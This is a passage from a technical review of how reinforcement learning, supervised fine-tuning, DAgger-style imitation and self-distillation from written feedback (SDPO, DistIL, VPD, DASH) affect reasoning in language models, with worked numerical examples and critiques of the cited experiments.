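*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) offers a way to reconcile these results. In controlled experiments, reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only when pretraining had covered the task thinly and the practice problems were just beyond what the model could do reliably. Standard mathematics and programming problems don't meet the first condition, which could explain why Yue and colleagues saw no new abilities there. The graph puzzle meets both conditions when the practice set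 includes medium puzzles. The model went from never solving the hard version in a long training run to solving it regularly, which is difficult to describe as better use of an existing ability.

### A curriculum with a few demonstrations

Cai and colleagues tried to build these conditions into training. They had a model attempt each problem up to 256 times and sorted the problems by how many attempts the model needed to solve them. They then fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems near the limit of its ability, trained it with GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty, and repeated the process three times.

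Across five models and three sets of mathematics problems, ordinary GRPO lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points, while the curriculum raised it by 9.8 points. Before training, the models failed on 538 problems in total, counting each model separately. After the curriculum, they solved 226 of these. The number of unsolved problems fell only to 350, because the models also failed on 38 that they had solved before.

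The result supports the idea that a model can learn to solve problems it couldn't solve before. But the curriculum, unlike ordinary GRPO, included demonstrations, so the main comparison can't separate their effect from that of choosing problems by difficulty.

Some of the starting scores also look implausibly low. One of the five models, an 8-billion-weight reasoning model from DeepSeek, scored 0% on AIME 2024 with one attempt, while *DeepSeek-R1* lists 55.5% for an earlier model with 7 billion weights. Perhaps the test cut off long answers or didn't recognise their format. If so, some of the gain could come from fixing this problem rather than from better reasoning.

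The dispute also depends on what counts as an ability. In the earlier example, training raised the success rate on eight problems from 2% to 60%. Suppose a longer problem has five parts, each as difficult as one of those eight. The untrained model would solve the whole problem about three times in a billion attempts, while the trained model would solve it about 8% of the time. Yue and colleagues' measure would show no new ability on the parts, but only the trained model could realistically solve the longer problem. For planning tasks with many steps, greater reliability can have much the same effect as a new ability.

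### Random rewards and the choice of model

An improvement after training doesn't prove that the model learned from the right-or-wrong signal. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained Alibaba's mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards unrelated to whether its answers were right. Random rewards raised its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by about 21 percentage points, compared with about 29 for rewards for correct answers. Other model families, such as Llama and OLMo, generally gained little or nothing from random rewards.

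Random scores contain no information about mathematics, so the ability must have come from earlier training. Qwen often worked through problems by writing computer code, even though it couldn't run the code, and it was more accurate when it did this. After training, it wrote code more often. The researchers attribute the gain largely to GRPO's limit on the size of updates, which can favour behaviour that is already common even when the rewards are random. This improves a model whose common habits are useful, but may not improve others.

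This is a problem for research that relies on one family of models. A new training method may seem to work on Qwen when almost any training would have helped. The graph-search study used only a Qwen model, and four of Cai and colleagues' five models were Qwen models or derived from them. The fifth was a Llama model, and after ordinary GRPO its pass@256 fell on all three sets of problems, including from 73.6% to 55.4% on MATH-500, whereas that of Qwen3-8B rose on all three. Depending on which of these two models they tested, researchers could have reached opposite conclusions about whether reinforcement learning lets a model solve problems it couldn't solve before.

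## What do demonstrations add, and where do they fall short?

A model can learn from a demonstration of a problem it has never solved, whereas a right-or-wrong signal teaches it nothing until an attempt succeeds. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the weights to make

loss = −(1/n) × [log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log π(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)]

as small as possible, averaged over the demonstrations. Here x is the problem, y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the teacher's solution, and π is the probability the model gives to each token after reading the teacher's earlier ones.

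So the loss rewards predicting the teacher's next token in situations the teacher encountered. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), a paper on training models to use websites, notes that every token has the same weight, 1/n, whether it is part of an action or filler. In the algebra demonstration, the plus sign in "4 + 10" has the same weight as the equals sign before it, although only an error in the plus sign is likely to make the answer wrong.

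### How one slip can spoil the rest

Suppose a model has to complete H = 50 steps, and it gets a step wrong 1% of the time (ε = 0.01) when everything before that step matches a demonstration. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the model would make εH = 0.5 mistakes on average.

But the first slip can lead to a situation that no demonstration covers. In the worst case, the model then gets every remaining step wrong. The chance that it has slipped by step t is 1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ, which is at most εt. Adding this up over all the steps gives

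expected mistakes ≤ ε(1 + 2 + … + H) = εH(H + 1)/2

or 12.75 for this example. The exact sum is 10.9, about 22 times as many mistakes as before. With 100 steps, it would be about 37.

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that an imitator's mistakes can grow with the square of the number of steps, up to a limit of εH², or 25 mistakes here. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) states the limit as the smaller of H and εH². Compounding can come close to the simple calculation above. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives an exact formula for one sequence-prediction problem, which yields 9.4 mistakes for these values.

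How much the extra mistakes matter depends on the scoring. If any mistake ruins the final answer, the model fails on 39.5% of attempts, no matter how many mistakes follow the first. The extra mistakes matter more when each step is scored separately, as in driving, or when the model could still have recovered from the first mistake.

### Labelling the learner's own attempts

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

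1. The teacher gives demonstrations, and the learner trains on them.
2. The learner makes its own attempts.
3. The teacher labels each situation the learner reached with the step the teacher would take there.
4. The learner trains on all the labels collected so far, then makes new attempts.

With this method, the teacher eventually sees the line "5x − 3x = 4 − 10" and can show the student how to continue from it. The labels may still not include an explanation of what was wrong with the line.

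DAgger's guarantee depends on how well the teacher can recover. Let u be the most that one wrong step can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. A learner with error rate ε in the situations it actually reaches then has an extra cost of at most uεH. If recovery costs three steps, this comes to 3 × 0.01 × 50 = 1.5. If recovery is impossible, u can be as large as H, and the limit is εH² again. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that in the worst case no method can avoid this quadratic growth, even if the learner can question the teacher. Ross and colleagues nevertheless found that DAgger did better than earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game and playing *Super Mario Bros.*

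### A less pessimistic analysis

The quadratic limit assumes a given error rate per step. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, instead asked how well a learner can do with a given number of demonstrations. Behaviour cloning, the older name for training on a teacher's actions, includes supervised fine-tuning.

The analysis relies on the logarithm in the loss. Adding the logarithms of the token probabilities gives the logarithm of the probability of the whole solution, so the training fits whole solutions as well as single steps. If the teacher always takes the same step in the same situation, fitting whole solutions limits the chance that the learner departs from the teacher anywhere in the solution. If that chance is 2%, the learner makes at most 0.02 × 50 = 1 mistake on average over 50 steps, even if it never recovers.

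With n demonstrations, the limit on the learner's shortfall in reward is proportional to

R × log|Π| / n

where R is the largest possible total reward and |Π| is the number of policies the learner could choose from. The length H doesn't appear, but it can affect the other quantities. R grows with H if every step earns a reward, and log|Π| grows with H if the learner needs a separate rule for each step. The table shows what happens to the limit when a task becomes ten times as long and the number of demonstrations stays the same.

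| How the task gives rewards | One rule for all steps | A separate rule for each step |
|---|---|---|
| One reward for the result | No change | 10 times as large |
| A reward at every step | 10 times as large | 100 times as large |

A language model uses the same weights at every step and is often judged only once, at the end, so it seems to belong in the most favourable cell. Foster and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the policies, questioning the teacher doesn't generally improve on training this way. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks didn't make imitation worse. Results from small language-generation experiments were mostly similar, though less clear.

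This is hard to reconcile with the many experiments in which learners do better when they train on their own attempts. One likely reason is that the proof assumes the learner can copy the teacher exactly. A small model may be unable to represent everything a large one does. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) finds that better training methods can reduce the growth of errors in this case, but that there is a limit to how much efficient methods can reduce it. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) reports that errors grew strongly with length when simulated robots imitated teachers that could observe more than the robots could. This fits the same explanation, since Foster and colleagues found little growth in similar tasks when the learner could copy the teacher.

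The teacher may also make mistakes. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, studied a teacher who takes a random step with probability η and a learner who wants to do as well as the teacher would without those random steps. A demonstration of H steps has no random steps with probability (1 − η)ᴴ. With 31 steps and η = 0.2, that is about one demonstration in a thousand. Sriraman and colleagues proved that a learner with only demonstrations may need a number of them that grows exponentially with H. If the learner can question the teacher during its own attempts, a number of attempts that grows with H² is enough. A bad answer then affects one label but not the rest of the attempt, because the learner doesn't act on it.

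The paper's experiments used sums of 31 numbers and school mathematics problems from GSM8K. Training on the learner's own attempts was much better with a noisy teacher and about as good with a clean one. The basic proofs make the unrealistic assumption that the learner knows how the noise works, but the paper extends some results to unknown noise.

### Do models memorise demonstrations?

A model that copies its teacher perfectly on the practice problems may still fail when the problems change. Chu and colleagues (2025) argued in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually has this result. They trained a Llama model with 11 billion weights on an arithmetic card game and a navigation task. According to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of reasoning models, fine-tuning worked well under the training conditions but poorly under new ones. Reinforcement learning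 with rewards for the outcome carried over to changes in both the rules and the images. The model still needed some fine-tuning before it could benefit from reinforcement learning, because it had to follow instructions and give its answers in a stable format.

Chu and colleagues considered whether their demonstrations were too uniform, so they tried more varied training data that included errors and messages from a checker. The model still memorised, and they concluded that the problem was fine-tuning itself, not the data.

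Several later papers dispute this conclusion. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, attribute much of the failure to training with one fixed set of instructions, which the model learned to ignore. When they varied the instructions, fine-tuned models could follow new ones. Demonstrations with written-out reasoning helped with harder problems, and combining the two changes matched or beat reinforcement learning in their tests. Chu and colleagues' failed attempt to add variety need not contradict these results, because it changed the attempts and messages the model saw but perhaps not the rule it had to follow.

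*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that Chu and colleagues trained on demonstrations without long reasoning, and that another study often cited for the same conclusion trained only briefly. Many comparisons also measure whether a model keeps its old abilities, which is different from whether it can apply a new one more widely.

The amount of data may matter too. If reinforcement learning makes eight attempts at each of 10,000 problems and half succeed, the model trains on 40,000 correct solutions, while a typical set of demonstrations might contain one per problem. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning generalised much better when it used as many correct attempts as reinforcement learning did. It generalised as well as reinforcement learning when they matched the total number of attempts, and better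 when they also mixed solutions from several sources. They tested only Qwen models, a family that has improved even with random rewards.

The claim that fine-tuning inherently makes models memorise therefore looks too strong. The criticism does not undermine the more limited claim that a small, uniform set of demonstrations often produces a narrow skill, and that someone has to add the variety that reinforcement learning gets from the model's own attempts.

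### The same facts for people and models

People can also memorise without understanding, so a fair comparison should give people and models the same material. Han and McClelland (2025) did this in *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don’t*, using an invented ranking of five famous Americans by chess ability. Learners saw true-or-false statements about neighbours in the ranking, always with the two people named in the same order, and received the right answers. For example, they might learn that Lincoln is better than Einstein and Einstein is better than Kennedy. The test covered every pair in both directions.

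People took about 10 repetitions to exceed 90% accuracy on the practice statements, whereas three fine-tuned models with 67 to 70 billion weights took about 35. All the models eventually got every practice statement right, but they did worse on the test:

| Ranking | People | Fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Einstein above Presley | 90% | 79% |
| Presley above Einstein | 86% | 73% |

These averages include the practice statements, which make up a fifth of the test. If the models got all of those right, their accuracy on new statements was about 73% and 66%, compared with 50% for guessing. On reversed statements, such as "Einstein is worse than Lincoln", the models did no better than chance.

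Most of the successful people said they had the full ranking in mind during the test, though nobody had told them to work it out. They were about 10 percentage points more accurate than the others. When Han and McClelland gave one of the models this ranking in its prompt, it answered almost perfectly. The model could use the ranking but didn't form it during fine-tuning.

The comparison somewhat favours people, because Han and McClelland excluded the 18 of 72 participants who hadn't learned the practice statements well enough. The task also tests facts about a ranking, so it is weak evidence of how models learn from worked solutions. The training examples contained no reasoning for the models to imitate, which is one of the conditions that critics of Chu and colleagues consider unfair to fine-tuning.

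### What reinforcement learning adds after demonstrations

Developers often fine-tune a model before starting reinforcement learning but report only the combined gain. Sagtani and Garg (2026) measured the two stages separately in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*. In each task, the model is given a faulty set-up for training an AI model, with excerpts from its logs, and has to name the fault, calculate quantities such as the true batch size, and correct the settings. A program checks each part and gives a score between 0 and 1, with partial credit.

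In a pilot, one pass through 1,200 demonstrations raised the average score on hard tasks from 0.311 to 0.785. Fifteen steps of GRPO, the method that compares attempts at the same problem, reached only 0.314. The full experiment used two passes through the demonstrations and 60 steps of GRPO:

| Training | Hard tasks | Altered tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.309 | 0.340 |
| GRPO only | 0.325 | 0.370 |
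| Demonstrations only | 0.828 | 0.855 |
| Demonstrations, then GRPO | 0.830 | 0.858 |

Sagtani and Garg planned in advance to compare the last two rows on particular kinds of task. On a 100-point scale, GRPO added 0.33 points on the altered tasks (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.68). It added 0.22 points on the hard tasks, too little to distinguish from zero.

The errors that remained after fine-tuning may explain why GRPO added so little. On 95 of the 160 hard tasks without a perfect score, the fine-tuned model's three test attempts all received the same score. GRPO provides no training signal when every attempt in a group gets the same score, and partial credit doesn't help when every attempt misses the same part.

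This is one unreviewed study of a single 3-billion-weight model on artificial tasks. The task generator wrote the demonstrations, so they were flawless, and the altered tasks were new variants of the same types of fault. Reinforcement learning was also limited to 7,680 attempts (60 steps of 16 problems, with eight attempts at each problem), compared with more than five million for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The result is good evidence that accurate demonstrations can be the better method to try first when they are easy to produce, but it doesn't show how much a long period of reinforcement learning would add.

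### Starting partway through a demonstration

A demonstration can also make reinforcement learning easier by giving the model part of the solution. *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (Xi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called R3. The model starts near the end of a correct solution, finishes it and receives a right-or-wrong signal. As training continues, the starting point moves back toward the beginning.

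A model that gets each step right 80% of the time almost never completes a 40-step solution. If a demonstration supplies the first 37 steps, the model succeeds about half the time. Once it gets each of the last three steps right 99% of the time, it can start one step earlier and still succeed about 78% of the time, so the right-or-wrong signal stays informative. If the starting point keeps moving back this way, training time in the ideal case grows in proportion to the number of steps instead of exponentially.

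Moving the starting point strictly backward worked only slightly better than ordinary reinforcement learning, possibly because the model specialised too much in the easy early stages. The final version mixed starting points from all parts of the demonstrations. Across eight reasoning tasks, it beat ordinary reinforcement learning by an average of 4.1 percentage points and fine-tuning by 5.4. These experiments used Llama2-7B, an old model. Xi and colleagues also reported the best result reached during training for the reinforcement learning methods, which may overstate their advantage over fine-tuning.

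*RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (Amani, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) introduces AdaBack, a method that shows the model the beginning of a solution. For each problem, AdaBack decides how much to show based on the model's past rewards on it, and shows less as the model improves.

An earlier version of the paper, from 2025, reports that AdaBack reliably solved an artificial task with hidden parity rules, while fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and the two in sequence all failed. Parity means whether a count is odd or even, so one wrong item changes the answer and an almost correct solution looks no better than a guess. That version also reports improvements over reinforcement learning, with or without fine-tuning first, on three sets of mathematics problems. AdaBack did well on school problems in base 7, where 12 is written as 15, and on pairs of problems joined to make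 longer ones. The researchers say that models acquired new reasoning abilities, which fits the earlier evidence that medium-difficulty problems can help a model reach its first success on hard ones.

### Using 128 demonstrations

R3 and AdaBack need a demonstration for every problem whose solution they reveal. Yan, Schwing and Wang (2026), in *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance*, used only 128, picked at random from a set of about 46,000 problems. For the rest, the model had only an answer key. Their method, FEST, runs ordinary GRPO on those problems. On the 128 others, it teaches the model to prefer the demonstration to its own attempt, by reducing

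−log σ(β(r⁺ − r⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here r⁺ is the logarithm of the ratio between the demonstration's current probability and its probability when training began, and r⁻ is the same measure for the model's attempt. The positive number β controls the strength of the preference. The size of each adjustment is proportional to σ(β(r⁻ − r⁺)), which is 0.5 at the start and falls to about 0.05 once β(r⁺ − r⁻) reaches 3. The demonstrations therefore have most of their influence early, before the model can memorise them.

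The better version of FEST averaged 42.4% on six mathematics tests. Reinforcement learning averaged 39.8% alone and 40.6% when it also used the 128 extra problems without their solutions. Adding fine-tuning on the demonstrations with a declining weight, but without comparing them with the model's own attempts, gave only 39.9%. The gains are modest and come from one Qwen mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters.

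Yan and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning alone did much better with a higher learning rate, which makes each update larger. At that rate, it matched one earlier method that used the full set of demonstrations. Previous papers may therefore have overstated the benefit of demonstrations by comparing them with poorly tuned reinforcement learning.

### A teacher for the learner's own tokens

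On-policy distillation needs no written solutions, but it does need a stronger model that can evaluate every token the learner produces. *Muted Distillation* (2026), which applies it to models that use tools, gives the score of a token as

advantage = log π_teacher(token) − log π_learner(token)

with both probabilities calculated after the same preceding text. If the learner gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the advantage is −2.3. If the teacher gives it 0.9, the advantage is +0.6. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) credits the method with more precise credit assignment and less compounding of errors than training on the teacher's own solutions.

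The method penalises the learner for doing things the teacher wouldn't do, but not for leaving out some of the teacher's approaches. If the teacher uses two good ways to solve a problem, the learner could end up using only one. Developers also need the teacher's token probabilities, which companies often don't provide for their commercial models.

*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) compared on-policy distillation with DAgger on software repairs, where a model searches files, edits code and runs commands over many turns. A weak learner often goes wrong early, so with on-policy distillation the teacher spends much of its effort scoring attempts that can no longer succeed. In the paper's version of DAgger, the teacher sometimes takes a turn in place of the learner, less often as training continues. At every turn, the teacher also writes the action it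 would take. The learner trains on these actions, so it doesn't need the teacher's probabilities.

With DAgger, a 4-billion-weight model solved 27.3% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and an 8-billion-weight model solved 29.8%. With on-policy distillation, they solved 23.4% and 26.2%. On a separate set of 100 problems, DAgger's advantage was only one problem for the smaller model and three for the larger. Both methods did better than GRPO and fine-tuning on the teacher's successful attempts. But Li and colleagues trained GRPO on only 293 tasks, though 2,338 were available for training, so the comparison with GRPO is weaker evidence than the comparison between DAgger and on-policy distillation.

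*Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) objects that DAgger trusts the teacher at every step, although teachers make mistakes and many actions can be judged only later. In its method, SCoRe, the teacher finds and corrects the first error in the learner's attempt. The learner then continues alone, and if the attempt succeeds, the verified part becomes a starting point for short runs of reinforcement learning.

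## Can models learn more from explanations than from scores?

A program's error message gives a model more information than a failing score does, and unlike a demonstration, it is about the model's own attempt. In theory, such feedback can make learning exponentially faster, and explanations help people apply what they learn to new cases. But GRPO uses only a number for each attempt, so researchers have had to find other ways to train models on written feedback.

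### Predicting explanations

An early approach made the learner predict the explanation. In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2022) trained agents that started with no knowledge of language. Each agent moved around a simulated room with four objects and earned a reward for choosing the odd one out. One object might be the only green one, while each texture and size was shared by two objects. The agent had to compare all four objects to find which feature mattered.

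A program wrote a description of each object the agent faced, such as "a large, striped, purple pentagon". After each choice, the program also named the features that made the choice right or wrong. The agent had to predict these texts as an extra output, and training used both the predictions and the rewards to adjust a single network. The agent needed no explanations during the test.

Agents that predicted explanations solved the task over 90% of the time in both a flat room and a three-dimensional one. Agents that learned only from rewards mastered part of the task in the flat room but stayed near chance in the three-dimensional one.

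Explanations also affected which feature the agents associated with reward. In one experiment, the correct object during training had a unique colour, shape and texture, so the rewards couldn't show which feature mattered. Agents trained without explanations relied on colour. In a test that separated the three features, agents whose explanations had mentioned only shape, or only texture, chose by that feature more than 85% of the time.

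In a harder task, agents had a wand that could change an object's features. They had three trials to discover which feature earned rewards, and could then use that knowledge in a fourth trial, where the reward was ten times as large. Only the agents trained with explanations learned to do this.

Predicting randomly chosen explanations had no benefit, so the extra work of predicting text did not produce these gains by itself. Giving the agents explanations as input didn't help either. The agents had to learn the language along with the task, which took up to about three billion steps in the three-dimensional room. A pretrained language model has already learned the language, so it may be able to use an explanation the first time it is given one.

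### Rereading an attempt with the error in view

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, built a training method on this ability to read feedback. They call it self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), and it has four steps:

1. The model makes several attempts at a problem, for example by writing programs.
2. It receives text about each failed attempt. This might be "division by zero", with the line number and the input that caused the crash. If another attempt at the same problem succeeded, the model can receive that solution too.
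3. With this text in its prompt, the model rereads its original attempt and calculates a new probability for each token. It doesn't write a new attempt.
4. Training changes the weights so that the model's probabilities without the text move toward its probabilities with the text.

The same model acts as the student, which sees only the problem, and the teacher, which also sees the feedback f. Training reduces the sum over all tokens of

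KL(π(next token | problem, attempt so far) ‖ π(next token | problem, f, attempt so far))

and treats the teacher's probabilities as fixed, so the teacher can't move toward the student and ignore the feedback.

Suppose a model is solving the algebra problem and has written "5x − 3x = 4". It gives a minus sign a probability of 0.7 and a plus sign 0.3, and it writes the minus. It then receives the comment "add 10 to both sides". When it rereads the line, it gives the minus sign 0.05 and the plus sign 0.95. SDPO calculates each token's advantage as in on-policy distillation, but with the model's own second reading as the teacher:

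- minus sign: ln(0.05 / 0.7) = −2.6
- plus sign: ln(0.95 / 0.3) = +1.2

Training makes the minus sign less probable and the plus sign more probable, although the model never wrote the plus. The comment hardly affects line 1, so the advantages there are close to zero. Line 4 is also penalized only slightly, as in on-policy distillation. The comment might lower the probability of its minus sign only from 0.97 to 0.90, giving an advantage of −0.07. GRPO, by contrast, would penalize all four lines equally.

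These probabilities are invented, but Hübotter and colleagues show a similar pattern in a real model. Qwen3-8B wrote a function that returned the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback was "Don't include n." When the model reread its code with that feedback, the probability fell mainly for the part that set the end of the range, even though the model hadn't been shown a correct program.

### How SDPO compares with training on verdicts

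The main test used LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 programming contest problems. Qwen3-8B solved 27.9% before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after SDPO. SDPO reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many attempts.

SDPO might do better than GRPO because it uses text or because it scores each token separately. To distinguish these effects, Hübotter and colleagues averaged SDPO's token scores into one score for the whole attempt. This version still beat GRPO, so the text was useful on its own. Keeping the token scores separate improved the result further.

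They also compared different kinds of feedback after 60 training steps:

| Text the teacher sees | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Error messages | 39.9% |
| The model's own successful attempt, if any | 42.6% |
| Both | 48.3% |
| Both, plus a copy of the failed attempt | 44.5% |

The extra copy made the teacher more likely to stick to the failed approach, which reduced exploration.

When a verifier gives only verdicts, SDPO uses a successful attempt as feedback for failed attempts at the same problem, so the feedback is a demonstration that the model wrote itself. If every attempt at a problem fails, there is no demonstration and the model learns nothing from it, as with GRPO. Across science questions and tool-use tasks, two models averaged about 70% with SDPO, compared with 67% for GRPO. The gains varied a lot. In chemistry, one model scored 80% with SDPO and about 57% with GRPO, but in biology the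 other did slightly better with GRPO.

Error messages can help a model before it first solves a problem. Hübotter and colleagues selected nine problems, each so hard that Qwen3-8B had less than a 3% chance of solving it in 64 attempts. When they trained the model with SDPO on one problem at a time, it found a solution within 2,750 attempts in 53.2% of cases. The unchanged model succeeded in 41.5% of cases through repeated attempts, and in 35.6% when the feedback was kept in a long conversation. They excluded problems that none of the three methods solved, so these rates would be lower for hard problems in general.

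At the start, the teacher could almost never solve these problems either, even with the feedback. It was still useful because it could recognise some of the choices that had caused a failure. SDPO can therefore get around the zero-reward problem that the methods in Prakash and Buvanesh's maze could not overcome, provided the environment produces informative errors.

SDPO also depends on how well the model can use the feedback. Its advantage over GRPO was small for the smallest Qwen3 models and grew with model size, and an older model with 1.5 billion weights did worse with SDPO than with GRPO.

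### A better teacher can still make the student worse

Self-distillation assumes that the feedback makes the model better at the task. Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, state this as

average reward with feedback − average reward without feedback ≥ 0

This assumption can fail if an error message is misleading or if the model misreads a good one. Agrawal and colleagues also prove that SDPO's loss can make the student worse even when the assumption holds.

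Their proof uses a choice between an excellent, a mediocre and a bad solution. The table illustrates this choice with invented probabilities. The last two columns show the student's probabilities after one small, idealised update with either SDPO's loss or DistIL, the method Agrawal and colleagues propose instead.

| Solution (reward) | Student | Teacher | After SDPO update | After DistIL update |
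|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent (1) | 5% | 60% | 8% | 10.5% |
| Mediocre (0.5) | 80% | 2% | 71% | 72% |
| Bad (0) | 15% | 38% | 21% | 17% |
| Average reward | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.47 |

The SDPO update multiplies each of the student's probabilities by (teacher / student)^0.1 and rescales them to add up to 100%. The teacher gives the mediocre solution almost no probability, so the student's probability for it falls quickly. About two-thirds of the lost probability goes to the bad solution, because the student initially gave it three times as much probability as the excellent one. If the student continued until it matched this teacher exactly, it would get the higher reward of 0.61. But in practice the teacher may change during training, and the student has to work without the feedback.

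DistIL, short for distributional imitation learning, extends DAgger. The teacher's label is its full set of probabilities instead of a single step, and the student minimises

−Σ π_teacher(token) × log π_student(token)

at each point in its own attempt. An idealised small update then moves every probability the same fraction of the way toward the teacher's. In the table, that fraction is one-tenth, so the reward rises by one-tenth of the gap. This guarantee assumes that the student's weights can represent the change. DistIL also assigns blame to early tokens that lead to disagreement later, whereas SDPO compares the student and teacher one token at a time.

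On the science questions, Qwen3-8B averaged 76.1% with DistIL, 73.0% with SDPO and 71.1% with the better version of GRPO. Agrawal and colleagues also trained models on 738 mathematics problems that a 4-billion-weight model had failed to solve in 512 attempts each. GRPO had no successes to learn from and left the models' test scores unchanged. DistIL, whose teacher was given the correct solutions, beat the next-best method on AIME 2025 by 3.8 percentage points for a 4-billion-weight model and 1.4 for Qwen3-8B.

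### Training the teacher and weighting its advice

If the model isn't good at using feedback, training can improve this skill directly. In *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation*, Li, Nijkamp and colleagues (2026) do this with a method called VPD. They train the teacher, which sees the feedback on each attempt, to give higher probabilities to attempts that passed and lower probabilities to those that failed. The student then makes five updates toward the improved teacher before the teacher trains again. VPD therefore uses both pass-or-fail results and written feedback. It takes 30% to 55% longer to run than SDPO.

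The gain was clearest for a small model. On the science questions, Qwen3-1.7B averaged 66.3% with SDPO, 69.8% with GRPO and 74.3% with VPD. This suggests that the small model had trouble using the feedback under SDPO and that VPD's training reduced the problem.

Three groups have now compared methods on LiveCodeBench v6 with Qwen3-8B:

| Experiments by | GRPO | SDPO | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
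| Hübotter and colleagues | 41.2% | 48.8% | |
| Li, Nijkamp and colleagues | 45.6% | 47.3% | 49.6% (VPD) |
| Agrawal and colleagues | 40.5% | 46.7% | 48.2% (DistIL) |

SDPO beat GRPO each time, by 1.7 to 7.6 points. The size of the lead may depend on how carefully each group tuned GRPO.

The DASH method leaves the teacher unchanged and adjusts how much each token counts. Hou, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DASH*, calculate the weight c of token k as

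cₖ = 1 + λₖ₋₁cₖ₋₁, where λₖ₋₁ = 1 / (1 + e^(5(dₖ₋₁ − d̄)))

Here d is the disagreement between the teacher and student at a token, d̄ is its average over the attempt, and the first token has a weight of 1. If disagreement stays at the average, λ is 0.5 and the weights settle at 2. If one token's disagreement is 0.5 above average, λ falls to about 0.08 and the next token's weight falls to about 1.15.

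DASH's weights could limit the damage from a teacher whose advice becomes less reliable after the student takes an unexpected turn, although Hou and colleagues designed them to respond to the pattern of disagreement over time, not to correct an unreliable teacher. DASH raised average scores on three mathematics competitions by 1.4 to 3.2 points over plain self-distillation. For every method they trained themselves, Hou and colleagues chose the model version that scored best on those same competitions, so all these scores are probably somewhat inflated.

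### When the model learns not to doubt itself

Self-distillation may not work even when the teacher has a large advantage. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave a 7-billion-weight reasoning model 100 mathematics problems. It scored 30% on its own and 98% with a full solution in its prompt. With the solution, its average answer also shrank from 13,054 tokens to 1,873, and words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check" fell from about 183 per answer to 9.

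Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct answers. Training on answers it had written without help lowered its AIME 2024 score only slightly, from 54.8% to 51.0%, but training on answers it had written while seeing a solution lowered the score to 20.2%. Both sets of answers were correct, but the second showed the model how to reason when it already knew the solution. On a new problem, it didn't have the solution and had lost much of its habit of checking.

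SDPO with full solutions as feedback caused similar damage, lowering the AIME score by about 40%, while GRPO raised it slightly. The damage was smaller when the feedback left out the solution's reasoning and included only its short final write-up.

Shorter answers might not be the cause of the decline, so Kim and colleagues ran GRPO with a penalty for uncertainty words. Performance fell again, though less than with SDPO. This is good evidence that losing these words, or the checks that go with them, contributes to the decline.

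The result seems to conflict with SDPO's success in science and programming. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to how varied the tasks were. The chemistry questions came from only six types, and the LiveCodeBench experiments used the same 131 problems for training and testing, although the final test included hidden cases. A model can work through familiar problems confidently and briefly. When they trained another model on up to 128 mathematics problems, SDPO quickly raised its score on those problems. With 512 problems, SDPO fell behind GRPO, and on unseen problems it did worse than the untrained model.

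Li, Nijkamp and colleagues also saw SDPO collapse both in mathematics and when they started from a model without instruction training. VPD delayed the collapse, but GRPO still did best in both cases. The gains from DASH and DistIL show that self-distillation doesn't always harm performance in mathematics. However, DASH's experiments used at most 200 updates and cut off the student's practice attempts at 1,024 tokens, so they may have been too short for serious harm to appear.

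Most of this evidence concerns full solutions, which are demonstrations as defined here. An error message reveals much less of the answer, so the model may be more likely to keep checking its work. The results with shorter solutions suggest this, but they don't show that explanations are safe for long mathematical reasoning.

### Retrying, explaining an answer and rewriting the prompt

A model can also use an explanation to write a new attempt, which a verifier then checks to see whether the explanation helped. In *MulFeRL* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), the model gets a critique only when every attempt at a problem fails. The critique identifies the main mistake and suggests a fix, and the model uses it to try again. If only some of the new attempts succeed, GRPO compares them with the ones that failed. If all succeed, training compares them with the previous, failed group. If all fail,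 the model gets another critique, up to a limit. Training ignores the problem if no attempt succeeds by then.

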